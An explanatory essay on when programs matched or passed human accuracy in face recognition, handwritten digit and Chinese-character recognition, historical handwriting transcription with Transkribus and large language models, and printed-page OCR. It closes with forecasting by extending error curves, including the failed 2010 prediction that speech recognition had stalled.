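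By 2020, the best programs had little room left to improve on good portraits. NIST (2020) reported in February that they failed to rank the right person first in close to 0.1% of searches, in galleries of 12 million people. It attributed most of the remaining errors to ageing over many years, facial injuries and poor images. NIST nonetheless rejected the claim that frontal face recognition was solved, partly because many programs on sale were far less accurate than the best.

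A program that must act alone also has to separate true matches from false ones, even when it ranks the right person first. According to NIST's September 2019 report, the similarity scores were too weak to do this for at least 5% of images, so a person had to decide.

Some of the measured error came from NIST's test set, which included images that did not belong there, such as profile views, tattoos and faces printed on T-shirts. When NIST removed them, every program's miss rate fell. At error rates near 0.1%, a few bad images per thousand can hide further improvement, much as faulty reference transcripts did on Switchboard.

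### The latest results

NIST's current ranking uses a stricter measure. A search counts as a miss unless the right person's score passes a threshold, which is set so that only 0.3% of searches for people outside the gallery return anyone (Biometric Update, *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*). The lowest miss rate at that setting in a gallery of 12 million mugshots is 0.12%, according to *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by Neurotechnology, whose own program missed 0.65%. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* gives the same figure as 99.88% accuracy and attributes the result to the French company Idemia in February 2023.

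This threshold is much stricter than the one in the series from 1993 to 2010. A 0.3% chance of a false positive spread over 12 million comparisons allows about one false match in four billion, while the older series allowed one in a thousand. The best programs of 2023 missed fewer people than the best program of 2010 while accepting a tiny fraction of the false matches, although the photographs were different. In July 2024 NEC's program missed 0.15% with false positives held to 0.1% of searches, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

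NIST then suspended its face tests until September 2025 to install new computers and introduce new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. Results from before and after the break may not be comparable.

In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its program ranked first in every mugshot test in the latest round, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. It also claimed over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching border photographs to visa photographs. The announcement is marketing and gives no absolute error rates, so it is better evidence that programs are still improving than of how accurate they have become. Even if the 40% figure is accurate, such gains on good portraits now amount to a few searches in ten thousand. There is more room for improvement on poor images and in reducing differences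 in accuracy between demographic groups.

### Programs against people

NIST's search tests compare programs with one another, and no person could look through 12 million faces. Tests that compare programs with people use pairs of photographs, and when programs matched people depends heavily on how the researchers chose the pairs.

O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues (2007) made an early comparison of people and seven leading programs in *Face Recognition Algorithms Surpass Humans Matching Faces over Changes in Illumination*. Each judged whether two photographs, taken under different lighting, showed the same person. The researchers used an older, simpler program to sort the pairs into easy and difficult ones. Six programs did better than people on the easy pairs, and three did better on the difficult pairs.

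A program had sorted the pairs, so "difficult" meant difficult for programs of that type. That probably put the machines at a disadvantage, which makes their lead on those pairs more impressive. However, the people were volunteers with no training in comparing faces. On this evidence, the best programs had passed untrained people on frontal portraits of strangers by 2007, well before deep learning.

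Machines took longer to match people on everyday photographs. Labeled Faces in the Wild is a collection of news photographs, mostly of public figures, with uncontrolled lighting, poses and expressions. Its standard test has 6,000 pairs of photographs, half of them showing the same person. Taigman, Yang and colleagues at Facebook (2014) reported in *DeepFace* that their network judged 97.35% of the pairs correctly, compared with 97.53% for people. They had trained it on 4.4 million photographs of about 4,000 people.

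The gap of 0.18 percentage points is about 11 pairs, so this was close to a tie. But the human figure of 97.53% comes from an earlier experiment by Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), who tested online workers on several versions of the photographs, and it was for photographs cropped tightly around the face. With the whole photograph, people were right 99.20% of the time. When the researchers hid only the face, people still scored 94.27%, presumably from hair, clothing and background.

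It was fair to compare DeepFace with people who saw cropped photographs, because DeepFace also worked from the face alone. But the higher figure is the better baseline for judging whether a program could replace a person looking at ordinary photographs, and against it DeepFace still made about three times as many errors as people. Google's FaceNet passed the higher figure in 2015 with 99.63%, so the choice of baseline changed the date of parity by about a year.

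The test also has only 3,000 different-person pairs, so it can't distinguish a program that wrongly accepts one stranger in ten thousand from one that wrongly accepts one in a million. That difference matters when searching a large gallery.

### Students, specialists and the 2018 comparison

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2018) compared programs with people of widely different skill. The 184 participants were 57 forensic facial examiners, who compare faces in detail for legal cases; 30 facial reviewers, who do quicker comparisons, for example to generate leads; 13 super-recognisers; 53 fingerprint examiners; and 31 students. They all rated the same 20 pairs of photographs on a seven-point scale. The researchers picked pairs that were hard for both people and programs. Examiners had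 three months and could use their usual tools.

The score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Since AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, it avoids the cut-off problem that Hahn and colleagues' experiment raised.

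The researchers ran four deep networks from 2015 to 2017 on the same pairs.

| Group | Median AUC of the group | First program to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.68 | 2015 (0.68) |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 | 2016 (0.76) |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 | 2017 (0.85) |
| Facial reviewers | 0.87 | 2017 (0.96) |
| Facial examiners | 0.93 | 2017 (0.96) |

On these pairs, programs went from the level of a typical student to slightly above that of a typical forensic examiner in about two years. Reaching the student level had taken them decades.

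The best program ranked above the examiners, but its lead is uncertain. Twelve of the pairs showed the same person and eight showed different people, which gives 96 possible comparisons of a same-person pair with a different-person pair. The difference between scores of 0.96 and 0.93 amounts to about three of those comparisons. Scores also varied widely within each group, and many examiners did better than the best program. The result is better evidence of rough parity with specialists in 2017 than of superiority.

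The 2018 result also seems to conflict with the 2007 one, in which several programs had already beaten ordinary people, probably because the tests used different kinds of photograph pairs. The 2007 pairs differed in lighting, while the 2018 pairs were among the hardest the researchers could find for both people and programs. Phillips and O'Toole's 2014 review of earlier contests, *Comparison of human and computer performance across face recognition experiments*, had found programs consistently ahead on frontal still photographs and people ahead on video and very difficult stills. Even when programs are compared only with students, the date of parity shifts by at least eight years depending on which photographs are used.

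NIST results show that programs have improved since 2017, so they have very probably become more accurate than the typical examiner on good portraits. We can't tell from those results how large their lead is on pairs as hard as those in the 2018 study.

### Familiar faces and strangers

These results surprise many people because they recognise friends easily. Matching two photographs of a stranger is a different task, and people are much worse at it.

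Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) demonstrated the difference in *Variability in photos of the same face*. They gave volunteers 40 photographs, 20 each of two Dutch celebrities, and asked them to make one pile per person. British volunteers, who didn't know the celebrities, typically made seven or eight piles, while Dutch volunteers, who did, nearly always made two. The British volunteers rarely put the two celebrities in the same pile, so nearly all their errors were false non-matches.

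The usual explanation is that being familiar with a face means knowing how it changes. Someone who has seen a friend tired, laughing, badly lit and ten years younger has learned which changes to ignore in that face. With a stranger, they have only the photograph, so they rely on hairstyle, lighting and the outline of the head, all of which can change between pictures.

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked Australian passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photographs. The officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed somebody else and rejected 6% that were genuine, and those with many years in the job did no better than recent recruits. The NEC program of 2010 accepted 0.1% of false pairs of visa photographs and rejected 0.3% of genuine ones. The comparison favours the program, because NIST paired strangers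 without regard to appearance while the Australian researchers used look-alikes. But the gap is so large that the program would probably still have beaten the officers at checking good portraits.

These results don't show how programs compare with people who know the face. The 2007 and 2018 studies tested people on strangers' faces. Labeled Faces in the Wild is partly an exception, because some of the online workers must have recognised the politicians and actors in it, which would have raised the human score. A fair comparison with a friend would first give the program many varied photographs of the same person. Doing as well as a border officer is therefore a much easier standard than doing as well as the person's sister, and programs met the easier standard years ago for clear portraits.

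### What a person and a program can do together

Phillips, Yates and colleagues also tested combining human ratings with the program's similarity scores. They converted the scores to the same scale as the ratings and averaged the two. For example, if a pair shows the same person, and an examiner leans slightly towards "different" with a rating of −1 while the program gives +3, the average is +1, which correctly favours "same".

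Averaging helps when the two judges make different mistakes. If both rely on the same misleading feature, such as a similar jawline, the average repeats the error. In the study, combining one examiner with the best program was more accurate than combining two examiners, which suggests that the program's mistakes differed from people's. The examiner and program together had a median AUC of 1.0, a perfect ranking of the 20 pairs, though a perfect median on so few pairs doesn't mean perfect accuracy in practice.

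In *Fusing Face-Verification Algorithms and Humans* (2007), O'Toole, Abdi and colleagues had found much the same with older programs. They used a statistical method to choose the best weight for each of seven programs' scores. The weighted combination had half the error rate of the best single program, and adding human ratings made it almost perfect, so people who were individually less accurate than the best programs could still improve the result.

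In practice, a program usually advises a person who makes the final decision. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams performing one-to-one face matching tasks*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) gave 160 people advice from a simulated program that was right 95% of the time. Most people became more accurate with the advice, but on average they still did worse than the program alone, because they overruled some correct answers and accepted some wrong ones.

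Searches are even harder for the human reviewer, because the program returns the faces in the gallery that look most like the target. A better program makes the task harder in one respect, because its wrong candidates are closer matches. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people lists of candidates from a passport database. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate.

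## How fast did the gap close in handwriting and printed text?

Programs roughly matched people on isolated handwritten digits in 2012 and passed them on isolated Chinese characters between 2013 and 2015. A date is much harder to give for whole pages, handwritten or printed, because researchers have rarely asked people to transcribe the same pages as the programs.

### Isolated digits

The standard test for digits is MNIST, which has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues built it at AT&T Bell Laboratories and compared methods on it in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (1995). The simplest method gave every pixel a weight for each digit and picked the digit with the highest total. It got 8.4% of the test images wrong. Comparing each image with the three most similar training images cut the error rate to 2.4%. Combining three convolutional networks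 gave the best result, 0.7%. A convolutional network checks for the same small strokes at every position in the image, so it is less likely to misread a digit that has shifted slightly.

Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, list later records and add their own.

| Year | Method | Wrong out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Weighted sum of pixels | 840 |
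| 1995 | Three convolutional networks combined | 70 |
| 2003 | One convolutional network, trained on distorted copies of the digits as well | 40 |
| 2011 | Committee of convolutional networks | 27 |
| 2012 | Average of 35 convolutional networks | 23 |
| | Estimate for people | about 20 |

After 1995 the lowest error rate on MNIST halved about once a decade, while the lowest error rate on the visa photographs in NIST's face tests halved every 16 months. MNIST left little room for improvement, since the best program of 1995 already made only about 50 more mistakes than people were estimated to make. In a 2017 blog post, srconstantin plotted the logarithm of the error rate on six image recognition tests and found steady progress on all of them except possibly MNIST.

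The 2012 result depended heavily on averaging. Cireşan and colleagues squeezed or stretched the digits to several widths, trained five networks on each version, and averaged all the outputs. A typical network had an error rate of 0.44%, while the averaged output of all 35 had an error rate of 0.23%. *Spatially-sparse convolutional neural networks* (2014) reported 0.31% for a single network.

The human error rate of about 0.2% is a weak estimate. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (Keysers, 2007) traces it to AT&T and notes that nobody had measured it on the whole test set. A small sample can't measure such a low error rate precisely. If the readers saw 1,000 digits, 0.2% would mean two mistakes, and one more mistake would have raised the rate to 0.3%. Keysers also quotes a rule of thumb that differences above 0.1 percentage points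 on MNIST may be significant. The 2012 program's error rate was within 0.03 points of the human estimate, which is too close to tell which was more accurate.

Some of the test images are ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Keysers found that certain 3s and 5s, 4s and 9s, and 8s and 9s can't be told apart from the image alone, including a digit labelled 9 that a sensible reader might call a 4. Cireşan and colleagues found broken strokes, strange shapes and wrong labels among their program's 23 errors, and its second guess matched the label in 20 of the 23. A program that does better on such images may only have learned to guess the labeller's choice.

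Another problem is that MNIST has no separate set of images for choosing between versions of a program, so a team could try many versions on the 10,000 test digits and publish the best score. Keysers points out that some teams avoided this by holding back part of the training set, but one can't always tell which teams did.

MNIST is also easier than the contest it grew out of. NIST had supplied training digits written by census workers and then tested programs on digits written by uncooperative high-school students. Teams that had error rates below 1% on the census workers' digits did much worse on the students'. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two groups' digits so that the training and test sets would be alike. This was sensible for comparing methods, but it removed the need to read digits from a new population of writers, which people do every day.

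Cireşan and colleagues tried the same design on a larger NIST collection that included letters. Its error rate was 0.77% on digits, three times as high as on MNIST, and 21% on letters when it had to distinguish capitals from small letters. Ignoring that distinction cut the letter error rate to 7.4%. A person would also struggle to tell whether a lone "o" is a capital without seeing the neighbouring letters. The researchers give no human score for these letters, so we can't work out the size of the gap from the 21%.

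When the handwriting line on the Our World in Data chart reaches the human level, it means that machines matched a rough estimate of how well people recognise cropped, centred digits.

### Isolated Chinese characters

The point at which machines matched people is better documented for Chinese characters. The International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition (ICDAR) held contests in 2011 and 2013 on recognising 3,755 common characters. Both used the same test set of 224,419 scanned characters, written by 60 people and already cut out of the surrounding text. The organisers of the 2013 contest also tested human readers, whose error rate was 3.87%, according to *Multi-Column Deep Neural Networks for Offline Handwritten Chinese Character Classification* (Cireşan and Schmidhuber, 2013).

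Older methods, which relied on measurements engineers designed by hand, had stalled at an error rate of a little over 7%. *High Performance Offline Handwritten Chinese Character Recognition Using GoogLeNet* (Zhong, Jin and Xie, 2015) describes how convolutional networks then replaced these methods. The last machine result in the table comes from *Building Fast and Compact Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017).

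| Date | Program | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Contest winner, from the Swiss institute IDSIA | 7.82% |
| 2013 | Contest winner, from Fujitsu | 5.23% |
| August 2013 | IDSIA's program after a correction | 4.21% |
| 2014 | Wu and colleagues, four networks voting | 3.94% |
| May 2015 | Zhong and colleagues, one network | 3.65% |
| May 2015 | Zhong and colleagues, ten networks averaged | 3.26% |
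| 2017 | One 12-layer network | 2.41% |
| 2013 | Human readers | 3.87% |

Machines therefore passed human accuracy on this test in May 2015. Wu and colleagues had fallen short by 0.07 percentage points the year before, or about 160 of the 224,419 test characters. The test set is more than twenty times the size of MNIST's, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point mean much more here than they do on MNIST. The best error rate more than halved between 2011 and 2015, then fell more slowly. The lowest listed in *A High-Performance CNN Method for Offline Handwritten Chinese Character Recognition and Visualization* (2018) was 2.36%, from four networks combined.

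A software mistake distorts the early part of this series. IDSIA's researchers trained their networks on images resized by one program, but the version they submitted to the contests used another. The second program's images looked similar but were grainier. After the 2013 contest, Cireşan and Schmidhuber fixed the problem, and their error rate fell from 5.58% to 4.21%, low enough to have won. The same fix cut their 2011 error rate from 7.82% to 5.78%. The methods of 2011 were therefore better than the contest showed, and a forecaster who used the official results would have overestimated the rate of improvement over the next two years.

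More training material also contributed. Cireşan and Schmidhuber trained on characters from at most 300 writers, while Zhong and colleagues used 720. Zhong and colleagues also used a deeper network, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change helped. Their best single network needed 28 megabytes of storage, compared with 2.46 gigabytes for the Fujitsu program.

Programs passed people earlier when they had a record of the pen's movement, as they do when someone writes on a tablet. In the 2013 contest, the winning program had an error rate of 2.61% on such characters and the runner-up 3.13%, compared with 4.81% for people. *ICDAR 2011 Chinese handwriting recognition competition* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2011) reports 4.23% for the best program in 2011. If this test set also stayed the same, programs were ahead two years before anyone measured the human baseline. They probably did better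 because they received the path of the pen, including the order of the strokes, while people presumably saw only the finished shapes.

Cireşan and Schmidhuber don't say how many people the organisers tested or how much time they had. People rarely read a character on its own, which may explain why literate adults had an error rate near 4% on common characters. In a sentence, they can usually identify an untidy character from its neighbours. Programs can benefit from context too. The ten-network program from 2015 had the right character among its first ten guesses 99.83% of the time, so a program that used data on which characters tend to follow one another could often pick the right one from the list.

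### Reading a line of handwriting

In running text, a person or a program has to divide the writing into characters. In the 2011 contest, the best program read 92.18% of isolated characters correctly but only 77.26% of characters in handwritten text, where the error rate was nearly three times as high. Joined-up Latin script has the same difficulty. The word "minimum" is largely a row of similar vertical strokes, so a program can't reliably cut it into letters before reading it, and it can't read the letters before it has separated them.

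Modern line recognisers avoid making the cuts in advance. Humphries, Leddy and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Archives*, outline the usual process:

1. The program cleans up the page image. It straightens the page, removes specks and often converts everything to black and white.
2. It finds the lines of text and cuts the page into strips.
3. A convolutional network moves along each strip and describes the strokes it finds there.
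4. A second network reads these descriptions as a sequence, so that strokes on either side can help to identify an unclear letter.
5. The program converts the sequence into text.

One common method for the last step scores every letter, and a "blank" that means no new letter, at each narrow position along the line. The program then merges repeats, then removes the blanks. If the best-scoring sequence is c, c, blank, a, a, t, the result is "cat". A double letter needs a blank in the middle, so l, blank, l becomes "ll". Developers can train the program with only a transcript of each line, without marking where each letter starts.

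Newer programs use a transformer, a network that learns which parts of the image and of the text transcribed so far are relevant to the next character. But mistakes in finding the lines of text still affect the final transcription. If the program separates two lines by cutting through the tails of letters in the upper one, even a perfect reader would have to work from a damaged image.

Programs of this kind do well on handwriting they have been trained on. Transkribus, the program most popular with historians, has a character error rate (CER) of about 4% on pages that resemble its training material. Humphries and colleagues report that on an unfamiliar writer's handwriting, its CER is between 8% and 25% and its word error rate (WER) between 15% and 50%. Users can train it further on one person's writing, but they must first transcribe at least 75 pages perfectly. In one project, researchers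 transcribed 558 manuscript pages to reduce the CER to 4.4% and the WER to 12.4%. Matching people, who can read a stranger's letter without such preparation, was a separate and harder problem.

### General-purpose models as readers

Developers train large language models to predict the next piece of text across an enormous range of writing, and multimodal versions also accept images. A historian can give a multimodal model a photograph of a page and ask for a transcript without first training it on the writer's handwriting.

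Standard collections such as IAM, a widely used set of English handwriting, are a poor test of these models because they may have been trained on the images or transcripts. Humphries and colleagues found evidence of this in early trials. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro has a safeguard that stops it from reproducing text from its training data, and the safeguard blocked nearly every document they tried from well-known online collections at McGill, Harvard and Michigan. The safeguard can misfire, as it later did on a notarial record with standard legal wording, but error rates on the suspect documents were also far lower than on material that had never been online.

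The team therefore built a private test from its own research photographs. It had 50 pages of English letters, diaries, memoranda and legal documents from 1761 to 1827, with 9,911 words in 33 hands. Some pages were microfilm scans and others phone pictures taken in dim rooms. Each program transcribed the whole set ten times.

| Method | WER, strict | WER, lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Transkribus, older model (PyLaia) | 27.0% | 17.4% |
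| Transkribus, newer model (Titan) | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.0% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Titan, then corrected by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.0% | 3.5% |

The lenient score ignores capitals and punctuation and accepts corrected spelling, such as "employed" where the writer put "employ'd". These differences made up about two-fifths of the language models' word errors under the strict score. The lenient score suits someone searching thousands of letters for a name, but an editor preparing a scholarly edition needs the strict one, because they would have to undo any modernised spelling.

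The two kinds of program also made different mistakes. By the lenient measure, the older Transkribus model's WER was 2.3 times its CER, while Claude's was 1.6 times. Misreading single letters raises WER more than CER, because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. Claude's errors were concentrated in fewer words, which suggests that it more often got a whole word wrong or left one out. A wrong but plausible word, like Whisper's fluent mistakes in noisy speech, is harder for a proofreader to notice than a misspelling such as "5everal".

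This difference helps to explain why the error rate barely changed when a model checked its own transcript against the image (last row of the table). Humphries and colleagues suggest that a model still rates its own mistakes as probable when it checks them. For example, where the writer put "furrs", a language model may write "furs" because that spelling is more common, and it will still rate "furs" as likely when it checks. If Transkribus returns "furr5", the language model can detect the error and identify "furrs" as the nearest fit. In face recognition, too, combinations worked best when the two judges made different errors.

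The combined result may slightly overstate accuracy, because the researchers made their reference transcripts by correcting Transkribus output by hand. Any Transkribus mistake they missed would count as correct, which favours Transkribus and any method that starts from its output. The results from language models alone don't have this advantage. The best of these came from pairing Claude and Gemini, with one correcting the other, and had a lenient WER of about 7%.

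Cost changed even more than accuracy. Each language model transcribed all 50 pages in about half a minute, for a cent a page or less. Transkribus took around 20 minutes to transcribe the same pages and cost 26 cents a page.

The test compares older and newer methods on the same pages, but it doesn't measure progress per year, because the team ran all of them in 2024. Other researchers soon studied the same question, including Crosilla, Klic and Colavizza (2025) in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition*. *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis* (2025) paired a handwriting program with a language model for abbreviated Latin court records. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the 2024 models several times, so current models probably make fewer errors on pages like these.

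### What do people score on the same pages?

Humphries and colleagues describe their best results as near human level, but they didn't test any people on the 50 pages. They compared the programs with published human error rates for other material:

- Transcribers of speech have a WER between 4% and 10%.
- Staff copying information from patients' medical records have an error rate of around 10%.
- Readers of early modern Italian manuscripts in an uncommon script had a WER between 35% and 43%.
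- Professional services that transcribe documents promise 99% accuracy if the image and the handwriting are clear.

The speech figure comes from Stolcke's work on telephone calls, and the range closely matches the disagreement between careful and hurried transcribers in that work. The figure reflects mumbled words and hesitations, which don't occur in a letter. The Italian study is the only one the team could find on historical documents, and its script was unusually hard. The 99% figure is a commercial promise with conditions, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement.

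The same program is ahead of people or behind them depending on which of these figures we choose. Its best WER under lenient scoring, 3.5%, is about a third of the medical-record figure and a tenth of the lowest Italian one, but three and a half times the error rate that professional services promise. Under strict scoring, its error rate is 9%, and the human studies may have used neither method of scoring capitals and spelling. The evidence shows that programs became much better at reading unfamiliar English handwriting, but not whether they now read it better than a student assistant.

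The missing measurement would not take long. The team reports that student assistants usually transcribe five to seven pages a day, so one assistant could finish the 50 pages in seven to ten working days. Using several assistants and an experienced archivist would give a range of human results, as IBM's separate transcribers did for telephone speech. Their work would need to be scored by the same rules as the programs' output, against reference transcripts that didn't start from any program's output.

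### Printed pages

Machines could read print before they could read handwriting. Humphries and colleagues date the first optical character recognition (OCR) systems to the early 1960s. These used template matching, in which the program compares the image of each character with a stored picture of every letter and picks the best fit. This works on sharp images of known typefaces but fails on unfamiliar fonts or blurred copies, because their characters don't match the stored pictures.

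By the late 1990s, programs that learned letter shapes from examples were doing better, and by the mid-2000s reliable software was widely available, including the commercial ABBYY FineReader and the free Tesseract. During the 1990s, the University of Nevada, Las Vegas ran annual accuracy tests of OCR programs. The testers compared each program's output with a carefully corrected text of the page so they could rank the programs. They did not test people on the same task.

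For print, we know how far programs were from a perfect text but not how far they were from people. The two gaps may be similar, since a careful reader makes very few mistakes on clean type, although a tired typist copying a long document makes more. Even at a CER of 1%, a page of 2,000 characters has 20 mistakes, and somebody has to read the whole page to find them.

As programs got better at recognising letters, a growing share of their errors came from page layout. A program that reads a two-column article straight across, joining each line on the left to its neighbour on the right, may identify every letter correctly and still produce nonsense. If a table has an empty cell and the program moves the remaining figures one place to the left, each number is correct but appears under the wrong heading. Position also carries much of the meaning in a formula, so a program that reads $x^2$ as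 $x2$ has recognised both symbols but missed that the 2 is an exponent.

Better recognition of letter shapes doesn't fix these errors, because the program has to work out which blocks belong together and what the spaces between them mean. People do this partly by following the sense of the text, such as noticing that a sentence at the bottom of one column continues at the top of the next. General-purpose models can use the same clues, which is one reason to expect them to do well on complicated pages.

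The usual error rates measure such mistakes badly. If a program reads every word correctly but puts the second half of a page before the first, its WER can be near 100%, because the scorer counts half the words as dropped and the same number as inserted. The shifted table might have a WER of zero if the scorer compares only the sequence of words, even though an accountant couldn't use it. Humphries and colleagues mention the same problem in handwriting, where a program may read each line accurately but put the lines in the wrong order.

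Newer document tests score reading order, tables and formulas separately from the text. One common method for scoring tables treats each table as a tree of rows and cells and counts the changes needed to turn the program's version into the correct one. Human baselines are harder to define for these tasks than for recognising letters. Two careful people may disagree about whether a caption belongs before or after a paragraph, or whether a merged heading counts as one cell or three, so a test needs rules for such cases before a person's score can be compared with a program's.

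## What can be forecast by extending an error curve through time?

The simplest forecast needs only a record of past results. The forecaster plots the lowest error rate by year, draws a curve through the points and extends it until it meets the human baseline.

The date depends heavily on whether that curve is a straight line or has a constant halving time. A third option adds an error floor, so that only the part of the error above the floor halves:

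$$E(t) = F + (E_0 - F)\,2^{-t/h}$$

Here E₀ is today's error rate, t is the number of years from now, h is the halving time and F is the floor. Setting F to zero gives plain halving. If people's error rate is H, the program reaches it after

$$t = h \log_2 \frac{E_0 - F}{H - F}$$

years. If the floor is as high as the human error rate, the program never gets there.

NIST's face tests show how far apart these forecasts can be. Suppose a forecaster in 2002 knows that the false non-match rate fell from 79% in 1993 to 20% in 2002, and draws each curve through those two points. The series has no human baseline, so this example uses a target of 1%.

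| Curve | Date for 1% error | Error in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | late 2004 | below zero |
| Constant halving (every 4.5 years) | about 2022 | 5.9% |
| Halving towards a 0.5% floor | about 2026 | 6.2% |
| What happened | about 2007 | 0.3% |

The straight line's date was about three years early, and by 2006 the line gave a negative error rate. The halving curve can't go below zero, but its date was about fourteen years late because progress sped up after 2002. The guess of a 0.5% floor was also wrong, since the best program of 2010 went below it.

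No one could have corrected that guess from the early results, because when error is 20% or more, a curve with a floor of 0.5% looks almost the same as one with no floor. The curves differ noticeably only when error gets close to the floor, and by then the program has usually passed the human baseline or stopped improving before reaching it.

### Extending the face series past 2010

Grother and colleagues report that the error rate fell from 79% to 0.3% over the whole 17 years. It therefore halved about eight times, or once every 2.1 years. A least-squares fit to the logarithms of all five results on the main series also gives 2.1 years. But halving would have taken more than seven years at the 1993–1997 rate and three and a half years at the 1997–2002 rate. After 2002 it took about 16 months.

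So a forecaster in 2010 had to choose between the long-run average rate of improvement and the faster recent rate. Extending the average gives a false non-match rate of 0.08% in 2014 and 0.02% in 2018, while extending the recent rate gives 0.04% and less than 0.005%. In NIST's 72,000 same-person comparisons, the 2018 forecasts amount to about 16 failures at the average rate and about 3 at the recent rate. Even if the faster trend had continued, there would soon have been too few visa photographs to measure it.

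Changing the test photographs can make progress look faster than it was. Live Science's *Feds* reported that face recognition had improved by a factor of 20 between the 2002 and 2006 tests. This compared the best programs' 20% failure rate on visa photographs in 2002 with a 1% rate on high-resolution laboratory portraits in 2006. On the same visa photographs, the best failure rate in 2006 was 2.6%, an improvement by a factor of about eight. Extending the twentyfold gain for another four years would have given a forecast of 0.05% for 2010, a sixth of the error rate that NIST found on the visa photographs that year.

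The later NIST results cited here have a similar problem. They come from other photographs and from searches of large galleries, so they can't confirm or refute the forecasts of 0.02% and 0.005%. The best we can do is compare rates of improvement. According to the trade magazine Machine Design, 5% of searches failed in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. (The 2010 figure is lower than the 8% that Grother and colleagues found in a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots. A smaller gallery could explain the difference, because accuracy falls as the gallery grows.)

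From 2010 to 2018 the failure rate halved every 21 months on average, between the two rates that a forecaster in 2010 might have chosen. If halving times carry over from one face test to another, the trend held up well over those eight years.

It would not have looked that way in the middle of the period. At the 2010–2014 rate, halving the error would have taken more than twelve years. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 30% more accurate now than in 2010* reports that the four groups that entered both the 2010 and 2013 tests had improved by only 10% to 30%. A forecaster checking the trend then would have had good reason to abandon it, just before the fastest improvement in the record. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition 20 times more accurate with advances in convolutional neural networks* reports that by 2018, programs from 28 developers were more accurate than the best program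 of late 2013, so the improvement did not depend on one exceptional laboratory.

Since then it has become harder to tell whether error rates have reached a floor or are just falling more slowly. Miss rates on good portraits were already near 0.1% in NIST's 2020 results, which left little error to remove. Yet IDEMIA Public Security claims to have cut its error on border photographs by over 40% between two entries. If those entries were about a year apart, its error was halving every 16 months or so, the same rate as in the 2000s. But a single company can also improve that quickly by catching up with its rivals.

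Error can also stay flat on one test while falling rapidly on another. NIST found that a few programs could match side-view photographs to a gallery of frontal ones almost as accurately as the best programs of about 2010 matched frontal photographs to each other. An error curve for frontal portraits could not have shown that improvement.

### The essay that declared speech recognition dead

A flat stretch in the error curve misled Fortner (2010), whose *Rest in Peas* was a widely discussed forecast about speech recognition. He argued that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" at about 80%, while people reached as much as 98%, and he supported this with a chart of NIST's results.

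Fortner's explanation was that programs guessed which words were likely, using statistics from ever larger collections of text. This works for common phrases, but the words that carry a sentence's meaning are often less predictable, so programs tend to replace them with more common words that sound similar. He wrote that more data and computing power no longer helped, and that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had found the situation unchanged in 2006. DARPA had moved its money elsewhere. He concluded that the approach had reached a dead end, and that machines would need something closer to human understanding to transcribe speech well.

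The economics blog EconLog (2010) quoted the essay as evidence that raw computing power is not enough to solve complex problems. In the comments, Mark Bahner objected that Fortner had chosen the Switchboard curve from NIST's chart, and that this curve ended in 2002. It therefore can't show that accuracy stayed flat from 2001 to 2010. Bahner added that another curve on the same chart, for conversational speech, continued to 2004 and was still improving.

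This objection seems decisive against the chart, because Fortner had treated a lack of measurements as a lack of progress. He also gave 2002 as the last year in which NIST tested conversational speech, although telephone test sets exist for 2003 and 2004. Bahner's other evidence was weaker. He cited the software company Nuance's claim that its dictation program was 99% accurate, but transcribing one person dictating to a computer is much easier than transcribing a telephone conversation between strangers.

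In *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, published in Speech Technology, Roberto Pieraccini, an executive at a company that made telephone speech systems, disputed the claim about funding. He wrote that after the attacks of September 2001, DARPA moved money from spoken dialogue systems to a large project on interpreting speech and text in many languages. He also argued that a single accuracy figure means little without a stated task, because programs tuned for a narrow task often exceeded 90%. He hoped that "some smart kid from a university somewhere will figure out a smarter recipe".

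Jeff Atwood also repeated the 80% ceiling in Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, where he dismissed handwriting recognition as having all but disappeared from new devices. Yet his post included evidence of progress. In 2004 Mike Bliss read a poem to his computer, which transcribed "it tries to understand" as "it tries to oven". When he repeated the experiment in 2008, after five minutes of training the program on his voice, it got all but two words right. One poem is weak evidence, but Bliss tested the same material twice, and Fortner's chart had no such repeated measurement for those years.

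The forecast proved wrong almost immediately. srconstantin dates a sudden improvement to 2011, when researchers combined deep neural networks with the older statistical design. In 2016, Microsoft's program matched the error rate of professional transcribers on Switchboard.

Fortner was right that progress had been slow, and arguably right that the methods of 2010 had little room for improvement. But he was wrong about the remedy, because the improvement came from better statistical learning with more data and faster processors, and the new programs didn't need a human-like understanding of language.

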